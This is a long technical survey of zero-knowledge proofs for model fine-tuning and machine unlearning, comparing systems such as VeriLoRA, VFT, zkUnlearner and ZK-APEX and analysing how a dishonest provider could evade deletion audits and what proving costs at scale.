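The reported proving time is 16.8 seconds per step at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16, for sequences of 2,048 tokens on a server with two to four 80-gigabyte chips. The extra chips can explain at most a factor of four in the difference from VeriLoRA. The paper doesn't give the size of its base model, so VFT may have used a much smaller one than VeriLoRA did.

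Unless the model was very small, another reason seems to be that VFT's proof leaves out most of the frozen model's computation. Doubling the adapters' rank from 8 to 16 raised the proving time by 86%. In a proof of the full forward and backward passes, the adapters are a tiny part of the work, so doubling their rank should hardly change the proving time.

The paper's description of the method supports this reading. According to the paper, the proof ties the activations to hashes and runs the backward pass with "fixed frozen Jacobians", meaning derivatives of the frozen layers that stay the same. A hash stops the prover from changing the activations later, but it doesn't show that the model produced them. The derivatives also can't stay the same, because those of softmax change with the input text.

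VFT's tolerance for rounding is a further problem. Its formula accepts any updated weight within a set distance of the exact result, and that distance includes an allowance of 0.003 for errors in softmax. At a typical learning rate of 0.0001, AdamW moves a weight by roughly 0.0001 per step. If the tolerance applies to each weight, as the formula is written, a dishonest developer could move every weight about thirty times as far as honest training would, in any direction, and still pass.

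The paper reports how the whole-number arithmetic affects the model, which Liao and colleagues don't. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 2.2% at rank 8 and 2.9% at rank 16. The size of the training run is less clear, because the paper counts 10,000 steps to a pass over the 200,000 main training examples, but a pass at the stated batch size of 64 takes 3,125.

### The cost of a 1,000-step run

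Neither paper gives a total for a run of 1,000 steps, but the published step times allow an estimate.

| System | Model | Proving one step | Proving 1,000 steps | Checking 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriLoRA | LLaMA-3.2 3B | 122 s | 34 hours | 31 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | OPT 13B | 249 s | 69 hours | 62 minutes |
| VFT, rank 8 | Not named | 16.8 s | 4.7 hours | 0.2 s |
| VFT, rank 16 | Not named | 31.2 s | 8.7 hours | 0.2 s |

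VFT's folding would add about a minute. VeriLoRA has no folding, so the verifier has to check 1,000 separate proofs.

The VeriLoRA totals in the table include one commitment to the frozen weights, which adds 3 to 9 minutes to the run. This follows the final version of the paper, which says that the commitment times are for the model's weights. The first version, *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), described the same times as covering the intermediate values of a step. Those values change at every step, so the prover would have to commit again each time, and the totals would rise to 77 hours for the smaller model and 223 hours for the larger.

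A VeriLoRA step also trains on one sample, so 1,000 steps cover only 1,000 samples. Developers normally use larger batches. With 64 samples per step, the default in VFT's tests, there would be 64 times as many intermediate values. Proving the run on one chip could then take up to 90 days for LLaMA-3.2 3B and 185 days for OPT 13B. Running 1,000 single-sample steps of LLaMA-3.2 3B without a proof takes 15 minutes.

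Split across 100 chips, the 69 hours for OPT 13B would come down to about 42 minutes.

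## What must a proof of unlearning show?

European Union law often lets people demand that an organization delete the data it holds about them. So does Britain's version, the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), which requires erasure "without undue delay". The EDPB, the board on which Europe's privacy regulators sit, lists six grounds for a request, such as withdrawn consent, and five exceptions, such as freedom of expression, in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). In 2025 the regulators collected answers from 764 organizations and rated their compliance "average". Some had used weak anonymization instead of deleting data, and others had trouble with backup copies.

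Data is harder to delete once a model has trained on it, because every training record can affect every weight. Regulators may still act against the model. Ireland's authority asked for guidance on this, and the EDPB (2024) responded with an opinion on AI models. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2024), when a developer has processed personal data unlawfully, a regulator may impose a fine, order the deletion of certain people's data, or order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model itself. The choice depends partly on whether the developer could retrain.

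Retraining without the record is the obvious way to comply, but the provider has reasons to avoid it. A large training run is expensive, and the new model may be worse. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) add in *The Measure of Deception* that a small change in the data can lead a neural network to a quite different solution, especially if the deleted records make up a whole category. The new model could then behave unlike the one customers know. The person who asked for deletion sees only a message saying that her data is gone.

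### Why inspecting the model can't settle the question

Suppose that the record (2, 6), which moved the model's one weight from 1 to 2.6 at a learning rate of 0.1, came from a customer called Ana. The record (4, 6) would also have moved the weight to 2.6, because the prediction is 4, the error is −2 and the slope is 2·(−2)·4 = −16, the same as for Ana's record. So would (1, 9) or any other record with y = x + 8/x. Nobody can tell from the weight of 2.6 which of these records the developer used.

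The same thing happens in real networks. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, found that an attacker who controls only the order of the training data can steer a model by choosing examples so that a training step approximates one the attacker wants. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, applied this to deletion and showed that training on a dataset with a record and training on one without it can produce the same weights, to within an arbitrarily small error.

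This undermines a natural definition of unlearning, under which a model has unlearned a record if training without it could have produced the same weights. The weight of 2.6 already meets that definition for Ana's record, so the provider can satisfy her request by doing nothing.

A test that an untouched model can pass doesn't distinguish providers who removed the data from those who didn't, and a provider can look for a substitute record after the deletion request arrives. Still, if another customer's record would have had the same effect as Ana's, perhaps the model holds nothing that is specifically hers. Thudi and colleagues compare this to building a Lego castle with a brick from one friend while keeping an identical brick from another as a spare. If the first friend wants his brick back, you could give him the spare and leave the castle alone.

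The provider could also hand over a log of the training run, with every intermediate set of weights and the records used at each step, so that an auditor can repeat any step. A thief who stole only the finished model would have to invent a whole run to fake this log, but the provider has the real log and needs to change only the steps that used the deleted record. For the one-weight model, it can replace (2, 6) with (4, 6), and the auditor's rerun still matches exactly. A second pass over the data would need a different substitute, because at a weight of 2.6 the two records would move the weight in opposite directions.

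Later work found that good substitutes are rare. Dixit and colleagues proved that, for linear regression, the records that match a given gradient occupy a small region of the space of possible records, and that this region shrinks in proportion to the error the auditor tolerates. For the one-weight model, the region is a thin strip around the curve y = x + 8/x. A randomly drawn record would almost never fall in it, so a forger would have to use odd-looking data, which an auditor could detect statistically. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured the errors in forgeries produced by existing attacks. These were often orders of magnitude larger than the differences that arise when different computers run the same step, so an auditor who repeated the steps would notice.

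These are good reasons to trust an auditor who has the log and the data, but Ana has neither, and the provider can't show her other people's records. She could plant a distinctive pattern in her data beforehand and test later whether the model still reacts to it. However, Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, point out that there is no theory of when such tests work. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a provider can make checkable claims only about the algorithm it ran, and they suggest checking those claims with cryptographic proofs of computation.

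### Three algorithms for unlearning

Let Δ(e, d) be the update that record d causes in pass e of training, which is −η times the gradient at the weights of that moment. If each step uses one record, training adds all these updates to the starting weights θ₀:

θ = θ₀ + Σₑ Σ_d Δ(e, d)

*Exact unlearning* retrains from the same start without the deleted record d*:

θ′ = θ₀ + Σₑ Σ_{d ≠ d*} Δ′(e, d)

The updates have a prime because the provider has to recompute them. Without d*, the weights follow a different path during training, so each remaining record produces a different update.

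Suppose a model trains for one pass on Ana's record (2, 6), then Ben's record (1, 2). Ana's record moves the weight from 1 to 2.6, an update of +1.6. The prediction for Ben is then 0.6 too high, so his record lowers the weight by 0.12, to 2.48. Retraining without Ana starts from 1, where the prediction for Ben is 1 too low, so his record raises the weight to 1.2.

*Amnesiac unlearning* saves the work of retraining. The provider stores every update during training and later subtracts the ones that came directly from the deleted record:

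θ′ = θ − Σₑ Δ(e, d*)

In the example this gives 2.48 − 1.6 = 0.88, which is 0.32 below the retrained weight of 1.2. The difference is Ana's indirect influence. Ben's update of −0.12 corrected an overshoot that her record had caused, and it stays in the model after her own update is subtracted. If Ana's record had come last, subtraction would have given exactly 1.2. The method also requires storing one update per image, which takes about 2 terabytes for each pass when a network has 10 million weights and 50,000 training images.

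*Optimization-based unlearning* needs no stored updates. The provider trains on the deleted record in reverse, raising the loss instead of lowering it, with a learning rate η̂ that it chooses for the purpose:

θ ← θ + η̂ · ∇L(θ; d*)

Starting from 2.48 with η̂ = 0.1, the weight falls to 2.06 after one step, 1.32 after two and −0.03 after three. The second step happens to land near the retrained weight, and the third goes far past it. The steps keep growing because the model's error on Ana's record grows, and the provider has to decide when to stop without knowing the retrained weight.

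Researchers call the last two methods approximate unlearning. Guo and colleagues' certified removal, one such method, mathematically limits how much influence can remain, but only if the provider actually ran the method. Retraining is the only one of the three with an obvious meaning for Ana. It can also take less computation than it sounds. Thudi and colleagues describe SISA, in which the provider splits the data into parts, trains a model on each and combines their answers, so that a deletion requires retraining only one of the models.

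### What the provider has to prove

Eisenhofer and colleagues derive their requirements by asking how a provider could cheat. If a provider proves only that it ran the unlearning algorithm, the inputs to that algorithm may be false, because nobody checked the original training. A provider that uses amnesiac unlearning could falsely claim that Ana's update was +0.01 and then correctly prove that it subtracted 0.01. It therefore has to prove the training as well. Even then, it could prove the deletion on Monday and put her record back in Tuesday's training run, so it also has to prove every later change to the model.

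In Eisenhofer and colleagues' protocol, the provider and its users first agree on functions for setting up the initial model, training it on new records, and unlearning. All three must be deterministic, with any randomness coming from a fixed seed. They compare this agreement to the start of a secure web connection, when browser and server agree on a cipher and everything afterwards depends on that choice being sound.

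The functions share a "state", which is whatever the method must keep between updates. For retraining, the state is the dataset, and for amnesiac unlearning it includes the stored updates.

After each change, the provider publishes a commitment made of four hashes, which cover the model, the state, the list of training records and the list of deleted records. Each record includes its owner's identifier, so two people with identical data have different records.

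The list of deleted records is a hash chain that starts from a fixed value s₀. If Cal's record is the first to be deleted, the provider computes s₁ = H(s₀, h_Cal), where h_Cal is the hash of his record. For each later deletion, the provider hashes the previous value together with the hash of the next deleted record. Only the latest value goes into the commitment. Nobody can remove a record from the chain, or insert one earlier, without changing every value after it.

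### One deletion, from request to check

The provider has deleted Cal's record and retrained on Ana's and Ben's, so the model's weight is 2.48. Ana now asks the provider to delete her record. The provider first confirms her identity, a step the protocol leaves to ordinary login methods. It may then wait for more requests and process them together.

It then runs the agreed unlearning function. With retraining, the new weight is 1.2. The provider strikes Ana's record from the training list, extends the deletion chain to s₂ = H(s₁, h_Ana), and publishes a new commitment with a proof of unlearning. This is a SNARK, and it shows that

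- the old training list and the old state match the previous commitment;
- the new training list is the old one without Ana's record, and the new deletion chain is the old one with her record added;
- the agreed unlearning function, applied to the old state and Ana's record, gives exactly the new state and the new model.

Ana also receives a proof of non-membership, which shows that her record isn't in the new dataset. The provider sends her s₁, and she hashes it with her own record and compares the result with s₂ in the public commitment. If they match, her record is on the deletion list. The SNARKs establish that no record is ever in both the deletion list and the training data, so hers can't be in the training data. If Dee's deletion had followed Ana's in the same batch, the provider would also send Dee's hash, and Ana would hash once more to reach the end of the chain.

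If the provider later trains on new records, its proof of training must show that the deletion list has not changed and that none of the new records is on it. If Ana's record were among the new records, the provider could not produce a valid proof.

To do this, each training proof has to work through the whole deletion list, so it takes longer as deletions accumulate. Someone also has to check all these later proofs, whether Ana, the other users, or an auditor they all trust. The checker must see the same sequence of commitments as everyone else, since a provider could otherwise show Ana one history and the public another.

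The protocol's hashes include no random value, so they hide only data that is hard to guess. In the variant with Dee, Ana holds the hash of Dee's record and could test guesses against it. She could learn a yes-or-no answer this way, but not a long medical file. Eisenhofer and colleagues leave a formal definition of privacy to future work.

### The security game

Cryptographers define security by describing a game and proving that no efficient attacker can win it except with negligible probability. In the game for unlearning, the attacker plays the provider. It chooses all the records, decides when to train and delete, and outputs its sequence of commitments and proofs, along with one record it claims to have deleted at some step k.

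Since the commitments hide the datasets, the game uses an extractor to recover the dataset behind each one. The attacker wins if the datasets match the commitments, every proof passes, and the record left the dataset at step k but is back in it at the end.

Eisenhofer and colleagues prove that this can happen only with negligible probability. Ana's proof of non-membership shows that her record was on the deletion list at step k. Every later proof shows that this list only grew and shares no entries with the training list. To win, the attacker would have to prove a false statement or find two records with the same hash, and Eisenhofer and colleagues assume that both are infeasible.

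The winning condition concerns only the datasets. The theorem holds for any three functions that the parties agree on, including an unlearning function that returns the model unchanged. If they agreed on that unlearning function, the provider could remove Ana's name from the list, leave the weight at 2.48, and still satisfy the definition. Even with a sound unlearning function, the provider might use a duplicate of the record under someone else's name, keep a copy outside the committed dataset, or pick minibatches that imitate the deleted record. *zkUnlearner* (2025) tries to prevent the last of these.

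### What the experiments measured

Eisenhofer and colleagues built the protocol with Spartan, a general-purpose proof system that needs no trusted party to set it up. They wrote the training and unlearning functions as circuits, which are lists of equations over a finite field. Each equation, or constraint, requires the product of two weighted sums of the secret values to equal a third weighted sum. They ran all the tests on a single server with two Intel processors and 256 gigabytes of memory.

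In the main test, the provider trained a linear regression model on 100 synthetic records with 10 features each, for three passes with one record per step. It then deleted 10 of the records.

| | Retraining | Amnesiac | Optimization-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints, training | 8.06 million | 8.13 million | 7.98 million |
| Proving the training | 4 min 32 s | 4 min 32 s | 4 min 31 s |
| Constraints, unlearning | 8.10 million | 0.62 million | 0.92 million |
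| Proving the unlearning | 4 min 58 s | 2 min 18 s | 53 s |
| Checking the unlearning proof | 1 min 48 s | 49 s | 20 s |

Making and checking a proof of non-membership took less than a second each.

The training consists of 300 updates, so each update takes about 27,000 constraints, for a model that needs a few dozen arithmetic operations. Checking the training proof took about a minute and a half. Anyone who had the data could repeat the training in well under a second, so at this size the proof keeps the data secret but saves the checker no effort. Another version of Spartan cuts checking to under a second, but proving then takes about 34 minutes, and each user needs eight minutes of one-time preparation.

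Amnesiac unlearning takes more than twice as long to prove as optimization-based unlearning, even though it needs only a handful of subtractions and its circuit is a third smaller. The provider has to show that the updates it subtracts are the ones it stored during training, which means hashing the whole store of about 3,000 numbers inside the proof. Optimization-based unlearning has no store to check. It takes 30 reverse steps, three for each deleted record, which amount to a short training run.

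Proving unlearning added 20% to the proving time with the optimization-based method and 51% with the amnesiac method. Retraining more than doubled it, because the provider has to prove a second full training run, and must do so again for every new batch of deletions. The 2022 preprint's conclusion that, compared with verifying the training, "verifying unlearning adds a small cost" is fair for the optimization-based method, but the final version of the paper leaves that sentence out. The deletion list was empty when these tests began, so the timings don't show how proofs slow down as the list grows.

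Proofs took longer to generate for larger models. Proving the training of a logistic regression on the same amount of data took 5 minutes 8 seconds. A neural network with two hidden units took 9 minutes 50 seconds, and one with four hidden units took 24 minutes 16 seconds, with 42 million constraints. The four-unit network has fewer than 50 weights and uses a simple polynomial in place of the sigmoid function.

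Eisenhofer and colleagues also trained linear regression models on seven small public datasets, and the models reached test accuracies of 73% to 92%. Proving time grew in proportion to the number of records times the number of features, from 2 minutes 22 seconds for 100 credit records with 6 features to 13 minutes 36 seconds for 554 records with 6 features. At that rate, proving three passes over the Adult census data would take nearly four days.

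When a model's training problem has a single optimum, a provider might instead use the method of Tan and colleagues to prove that its model is close to the optimum for the remaining data. But removing one record from tens of thousands may shift the optimum by less than the proof's tolerance, in which case the old model would pass unchanged.

The protocol accepts any secure SNARK, so faster proofs of training would speed it up. Eisenhofer and colleagues suggest using the systems of Garg and colleagues and of Abbaszadeh and colleagues. Retraining would still be slow to prove for a network of useful size. With the system of Abbaszadeh and colleagues, proving a single pass over CIFAR-10 would take 32 days for their largest network, and each batch of deletions would require proving every pass again. Proving three steps of optimization-based unlearning on the same network would take about 44 minutes.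 Ana would then have proof that the provider took three steps away from her record, which in the one-weight example left the weight at −0.03, whereas retraining would have put it at 1.2.

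## Does a valid proof of unlearning mean the data is gone?

Ana wants her record to have no effect on the model, and she wants nobody to hold a copy. A provider with a valid proof of unlearning could still retrain in a way that imitates her record, add the record back under another name, or keep it on a disk that the proof doesn't cover. Researchers have proposed a defense against each of these, but some are much better than others.

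### Deleting with a mask

In the protocol of Eisenhofer and colleagues, every deletion changes the committed dataset. *zkUnlearner*, a retraining system from Australia's CSIRO and the University of Melbourne, leaves the dataset unchanged. The provider instead commits to a second table, the mask, which has a 1 for each data value to keep and a 0 for each one to remove. The proof of training then multiplies each value by its mask bit.

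Suppose a dataset holds two numbers each for Ana, Ben and Cal, and Ana wants only her second number removed.

- Data: [2 5; 1 3; 4 1]
- Mask: [1 0; 1 1; 1 1]
- Data used in training: [2 0; 1 3; 4 1]

To remove a whole record, the provider needs only one bit per record, which multiplies the record's error: 0 removes the record and 1 keeps it. Zeroing the inputs would not be enough in a model that adds a constant to its predictions, because the model would still learn from the record's label. In the one-weight model, the errors for Ana's record (2, 6) and Ben's record (1, 2) are −4 and −1 when the weight is 1. The mask [0; 1] turns them into 0 and −1. The proof adds up the mask to count the remaining records, here one, and divides the total gradient of −2 by that count. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight moves to 1.2, the same value that retraining on Ben's record alone gave.

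Masks can also correct labels. If a picture of a dog is wrongly labeled [0 1], meaning "cat", the mask [1 1] flips both digits and gives [1 0], meaning "dog".

The proof stops the provider from restoring a deleted record by combining each new mask with the previous one, so that a bit stays 1 only if it is 1 in both. Once Ana's bit is 0, a new mask with a 1 in her place has no effect. Label masks lack this protection, because flipping a digit twice restores it. Every customer, including those who requested no changes, also checks and signs the commitment to the mask for their own data.

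The mask hides which records the provider deleted and how many. In the protocol of Eisenhofer and colleagues, the size of the circuit depends on the number of deletions, and a user who checks the deletion chain receives the hashes of the records deleted after hers. With a mask, the circuit and the dataset commitment are the same whether the provider deletes one record or a thousand. Keeping the same circuit also saves compilation time, which was up to 49 minutes per circuit for Eisenhofer and colleagues.

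With the mask, the provider must keep Ana's record to prove anything about later versions of the model, because the proof still takes the original dataset as a private input. In the retraining version of the older protocol, later proofs need only the hash of her record, so the provider can delete the record itself.

The benchmarks for *zkUnlearner* are tiny. They use Groth16, which produces very short proofs but needs a trusted setup, in which someone generates public parameters from secret numbers and must then destroy those numbers. The tests covered a single training step on an Intel Core i5 computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. With a batch of 50 records, proving took 0.37 seconds for a linear regression with four features and 0.94 seconds for a neural network with four inputs, four hidden units and four output labels. Setup took 8.9 seconds, and each proof was 192 bytes and took 0.2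 seconds to check. Proving time grows in proportion to the number of steps, so one pass over 50,000 records would take about 16 minutes for this neural network, which has roughly 40 weights.

The mask increased the number of constraints by 1.6% for the linear regression and 0.17% for the network. The increase is likely to stay small for larger models, since one multiplication per input value is little work compared with a training step.

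### Who picks the batches?

A provider that picks the training batches can look for combinations of the remaining records whose gradients resemble the ones Ana's record produced. Training on those combinations preserves some of her record's influence on the model, even though the record is no longer in the dataset.

Suliman and colleagues measured the errors that reveal a forged training log, but a provider that retrains on imitation batches leaves no such errors. It publishes the weights that those batches actually produced, so the proof is exactly correct. If the imitation is imprecise, the new model just keeps less of Ana's influence.

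*zkUnlearner* uses a verifiable random function to stop the provider from choosing which records go into each batch. The provider holds a secret key, and everyone knows the matching public key. For any input, the function produces a random-looking number and a proof that the number came from that key. These numbers determine the batches. With 256 records, one of them deleted, and batches of ten, a provider free to choose could search through about 2.7 × 10^17 batches, but with the random function it must use the 26 batches it is given in each pass.

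The paper proves that this makes a successful imitation much less likely, but it doesn't estimate the probability. Dixit and colleagues give some idea of it by proving, under conditions on the model's gradient, that the set of records able to imitate a given one shrinks like ε^((d−r)/2). Here ε is the tolerated error, d is the number of values in a record, and r is roughly the number of directions in which a record can change with little effect on the gradient. If ε is 0.01 and d − r is 20, this equals 10^−20. Random batches should therefore work well against a provider that has to rely on luck, unless the dataset contains records very similar to Ana's.

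The weak point is that the provider owns the key. It can calculate all the random numbers in advance, which the paper presents as a convenience. If it can also choose the key or the inputs after seeing the data, it can keep trying until it gets batches it likes, as developers can with training seeds. Fixing the key before any data arrives, and mixing in a public random number published after the provider commits to the dataset, would close this gap. (The paper's formula for choosing a record also has a slip. It takes the random number modulo one less than the number of records, so it can never pick one of them.)

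*zkUnlearner* also wrongly describes the framework of Eisenhofer and colleagues as limited to training on the full dataset at every step. Their experiments used one record per step. The provider can't choose the batches in that framework either, as long as somebody else sets the agreed seed.

### Records that resemble the deleted one

Random batches can't remove the influence of a near-copy of Ana's record, because each pass over the data normally uses every remaining record. *zkUnlearner* adds a similarity test for such copies. Before each update, the provider proves whether each record in the batch has a gradient within a set distance of the one the deleted record would have produced. Records within that distance count as suspicious.

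In the one-weight model, at a weight of 1, Ana's record has a gradient of −16 and Ben's has −2. The distance between them is 14, so Ben's record passes. The test flags the record (4, 6) because its gradient is also −16. At a weight of 2.6, the gradient is 35.2 for (4, 6) and −3.2 for Ana's record. A chance match at one step can therefore disappear at the next, but a true copy of Ana's record matches at every step.

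The test is likely to raise many false alarms late in training. Once a model fits its data well, most gradients are close to zero and therefore close to one another. At a weight of 2, the records (1, 2) and (3, 6) both have a gradient of zero. If Ben had asked to delete (1, 2), the test would flag (3, 6) even if it belonged to someone else. With a fixed distance that works at the start of training, the test may flag almost every record at the end.

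It is also unclear what to do with a flagged record. Deleting it might infringe the rights of the person who supplied it, and malicious customers could use deletion requests to remove other people's data from the model. Each extra deletion also adds work. The paper lists these objections and leaves the question open. If Dee's record happens to match Ana's, Ana has no obvious claim on it, so a flag can at most prompt someone to ask where the record came from.

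Proving the test took 0.62 seconds for a linear regression with 50 records. That probably includes the training step, which took 0.37 seconds, because according to the paper the test adds only hundreds of constraints, far fewer than the step. None of the experiments tried a forgery, so they don't show how often the test would catch one. The provider again has to keep Ana's record, because it needs the record to calculate her gradient.

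### The same record under another name

The protocol of Eisenhofer and colleagues attaches the owner's identifier to each record. A provider could therefore delete Ana's record, add the same data under an invented customer, Eve, and train on it again, and Ana's proof of non-membership would remain valid. The provider could also add the data under the name of a real customer who colludes with it. The paper calls these "Sybil" records and excludes them from its guarantee.

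It suggests that a public log could help, similar to Certificate Transparency, which publicly records website certificates so that anyone can spot one issued wrongly. The provider would log every data point it adds, and an auditor could compare new entries with old ones. The log would have to fingerprint the data without the owner's identifier, so that Ana's entry and Eve's would match.

Such a log would catch exact copies, but changing one digit would produce a different fingerprint. The similarity test in *zkUnlearner* could catch an altered copy if the provider had to run it in every later round of training. Neither method can tell an invented Eve from a real person who has the same data as Ana. Such matches are unlikely with long medical files, but they would be common with records that contain only an age and a postcode. Fingerprints of such short records would also let outsiders guess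 what is in them. Requiring contributors to prove their identity would make it harder to invent customers, but it wouldn't stop collusion.

### Copies outside the proof

Copying a file doesn't change any commitment, so a proof about committed data can't show that no other copy of the data exists. A provider could complete every step of the protocol and still run the model from before unlearning for some customers.

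Erasure can be proved in special cases. Eisenhofer and colleagues cite a 2010 method by Perito and Tsudik for small embedded devices. The verifier sends the device enough random data to fill its whole memory, and the device can answer correctly only if it has stored all of it, which overwrites whatever was there. This works because the verifier knows how much memory the device has. It would not work for a cloud company, which can always store data on another disk.

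*FHorgEt* (Balbás, Fiore and colleagues, 2026) argues that a definition of secure unlearning should require the data to stay confidential throughout training, use and deletion. In its system, a group of servers trains the model, answers queries and carries out deletions using fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it. The system also uses secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties compute a result together without showing each other their inputs. No single server in such a system can decrypt the data, so a server that keeps a copy can't read it.

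The guarantee holds only if at least one server is honest, because the servers could recover everything if they all colluded. The basic version also assumes that the servers are "honest-but-curious", meaning that they follow the protocol but may try to learn from what they see. Such servers are much weaker opponents than the provider in the protocol of Eisenhofer and colleagues, who may refuse to unlearn at all. Balbás and colleagues say that standard techniques extend the system to servers that break the rules, though this would add overhead.

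They built a proof of concept and report that unlearning adds no significant overhead to training under homomorphic encryption. But such training is already far slower than ordinary training, so this result is little evidence that a company could afford the system. The company would also be unable to read its own model, and would need at least one partner that customers trust not to collude with it.

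Encryption can also stop a server from selectively ignoring deletion requests. *Oblivious Exact (Un)Learning of Extremely Randomized Trees* (Azogagh, Birba and colleagues, 2025) presents a decision-tree model for which a deletion looks the same to the server as ordinary training or a prediction, so the server can't single out deletions and skip them.

### Unlearning on people's own devices

The problem is different when a company ships a model to many phones and each phone adapts it to its owner's private data. If the company later has to remove some of its own training data, each phone must update its adapted copy, which the company isn't allowed to see. The phone is now the prover and the company is the verifier.

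Maheri, Davidson and Haddadi (2025), in *Verifiable Unlearning on Edge*, proposed a method that avoids retraining. The company works out which weights matter most for the data it wants to remove and sends each phone a list of them. The phone sets those weights to zero, then adjusts the rest so the model still works well on the owner's data.

The adjustment comes from a formula for shrinking neural networks, which uses a matrix C that describes how quickly the loss on the owner's data rises as the weights change. Suppose a model has the weights 3 and 2, C = [2 1; 1 2], and the company wants to remove the first weight. The predicted rise in loss for a change δ is ½·δᵀCδ. Setting the first weight to zero means δ₁ = −3, and the predicted rise is then smallest when 1·(−3) + 2·δ₂ = 0, so δ₂ = 1.5. The new weights are 0 and 3.5, and the predicted rise is 6.75, compared with 9 if the second weight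 had stayed at 2.

Finding the best δ for a large model takes a lot of computation, but the proof only has to confirm that δ satisfies a few linear equations like the one above. The proof involves no activation functions or softmax, and because it involves no training steps, a dishonest prover has no batches to choose.

In the first test, on an image classifier, the company tried to remove the class "birds" by zeroing 2% of the weights in one type of layer. Accuracy on birds fell from 93.7% to 59.5%, while accuracy on the owner's pictures fell only from 71.5% to 70.9%. A model trained without pictures labeled as birds could not name one, so an accuracy of nearly 60% shows that the model kept much of what it had learned about birds. The paper left the question of how much computation the proofs need to future work.

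In *ZK-APEX*, Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues (2025) developed the method further and measured that cost. In their main test, they used ViT-B/16, an image model with about 86 million weights, and removed 33,600 randomly chosen training images, 2.6% of the total. The company's mask covered 4% of the weights in the same type of layer.

| | Accuracy on removed images | Accuracy on owner's images | Proving time |
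|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 89.5% | 81.0% | |
| Mask only | 50.2% | 74.3% | 1.5 hours |
| Mask and adjustment (ZK-APEX) | 50.2% | 80.9% | 2 hours |
| Retraining | 50.1% | 81.0% | 25 million hours (estimate) |

The proof needed 0.7 gigabytes of memory on a server with 32 virtual processors. It was 401.5 megabytes and took ten minutes to check, so checking one proof from each of a million phones would take about 19 years of machine time. Batching deletion requests reduces the number of proofs, because each phone needs only one per batch. Tests on an iPhone covered single layers. The times appear to be in hours, at about 1.1 per layer, so all twelve layers would take around 13 hours.

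The claim that this is more than ten million times faster than proving retraining is much less solid. The researchers timed small pieces of the calculation and scaled them up. Their figure for gradient-based unlearning works out to 146 hours per image, whereas Liao and colleagues, using a graphics chip, reported about two minutes for a fine-tuning step on a language model 35 times as large. The retraining estimate is also only five times the estimate for one pass over the removed images, although the remaining data is about 37 times as large as the removed data.

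The evidence of forgetting is fairly good for this test, since the unlearned model closely matched a retrained one. This held for removals of up to 10% of the training data, but at 20% the unlearned model forgot noticeably less than the retrained one. The paper also tested whether an attacker could tell from the model's outputs which images it had trained on. The attacker's score fell from 54.0 to 50.2, where 50 is pure guessing, so there was little to detect even before unlearning. For OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million weights, ZK-APEX removed some of the Scala code in its training data. Accuracy on that code fell from 65.3% to 61.8%, compared with 61.5% after retraining. The paper gives no proving times for this model.

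All of these measurements are based on the model's outputs. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) showed that a dishonest provider can pass tests of this kind without changing the model's internal representations.

The proof in ZK-APEX shows only that the phone applied the agreed formula to the committed model, and the paper says that forgetting "is not a cryptographic guarantee". The proof also assumes that the phone committed to the model it really uses. The paper suggests checking this with a proof of training, but calls such proofs impractical on phones. The old model may also remain in the phone's storage. To make sure the phone uses the new one, the company would have to demand a proof with every prediction.

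The proof also doesn't show that the matrix C, which the phone commits to, came from the owner's data. In the two-weight example, the matrix [20 6; 6 2] would make it valid to move the second weight from 2 to 11, because 6·(−3) + 2·9 = 0. A phone that could choose its matrix after seeing the mask could therefore use the adjustment to change the remaining weights almost arbitrarily, and perhaps undo the forgetting. The protocol makes this harder by having the phone commit to C before the company sends the mask.

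The person whose data the company is removing doesn't take part in this protocol. The phones prove to the company that they zeroed the weights on its list, but she has to trust that the company listed the right weights.

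## Why may proving the training of a billion-parameter model be impractical?

Retraining without the deleted data is the most clearly defined kind of unlearning, and proving it requires a proof of training. Researchers who study how governments could check on AI developers have mostly concluded that such proofs are infeasible for the largest models.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that AI chips occasionally log fingerprints of the weights in their memory, so that inspectors could later find out what the owner had trained. The inspectors would have to check the developer's account of each training run without seeing the data or the weights. Shavit writes that zero-knowledge proofs could do this in principle, but that they "cannot efficiently execute" anything as demanding as a long series of updates to a model with billions of weights. He suggests that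 a neutral cluster of chips, trusted by both the developer and the inspectors, repeat parts of the run and report only whether the results matched.

He gives no calculation. Elsewhere in the paper he refers to "large efficiency penalties" and cites two systems, one in which several parties train a network together and one that proves the outputs of image networks. This was a fair reading of the field in March 2023, because proofs of training for networks with millions of weights came later. He sees a use for zero-knowledge proofs in smaller tasks, such as showing how far apart two hidden sets of weights are.

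*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the think tank RAND, lists two drawbacks of zero-knowledge proofs: they have an overhead of about 500,000 times, and existing systems reveal the model's architecture.

Baker and colleagues estimate in a footnote that proving a language model's output takes about 536,000 times as long as computing it without a proof. They use results from zkLLM, a system by Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) that proves the outputs of language models. It took 803 seconds on an A100 chip to prove one run of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, which Baker and colleagues count as one token per 803 seconds. In a benchmark they found, the same model produced 668 tokens per second without proofs, and 803 × 668 is about 536,000.

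This estimate is for using a model, not training one, although *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) cited it as a training overhead. It is also far too high, because the 803 seconds covered a pass over 2,048 tokens. That is 0.39 seconds per token, which cuts the ratio to about 260. The benchmark seems to be Hugging Face's *Llama 2 on Amazon SageMaker a Benchmark*, which gives 688 tokens per second, not 668, and used a type of Amazon server with eight A100s.

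But 260 is too low for training. The benchmark generated text one token at a time for 20 users, which leaves much of a chip idle, whereas a training step reads whole sequences at once. Passing 2,048 tokens through 13 billion weights takes about 27 trillion multiplications and as many additions, which an A100 at top speed finishes in 0.17 seconds. The proof took up to 4,700 times as long. Real code rarely gets much more than half of a chip's top speed, so a few thousand times is a reasonable figure for the forward pass.

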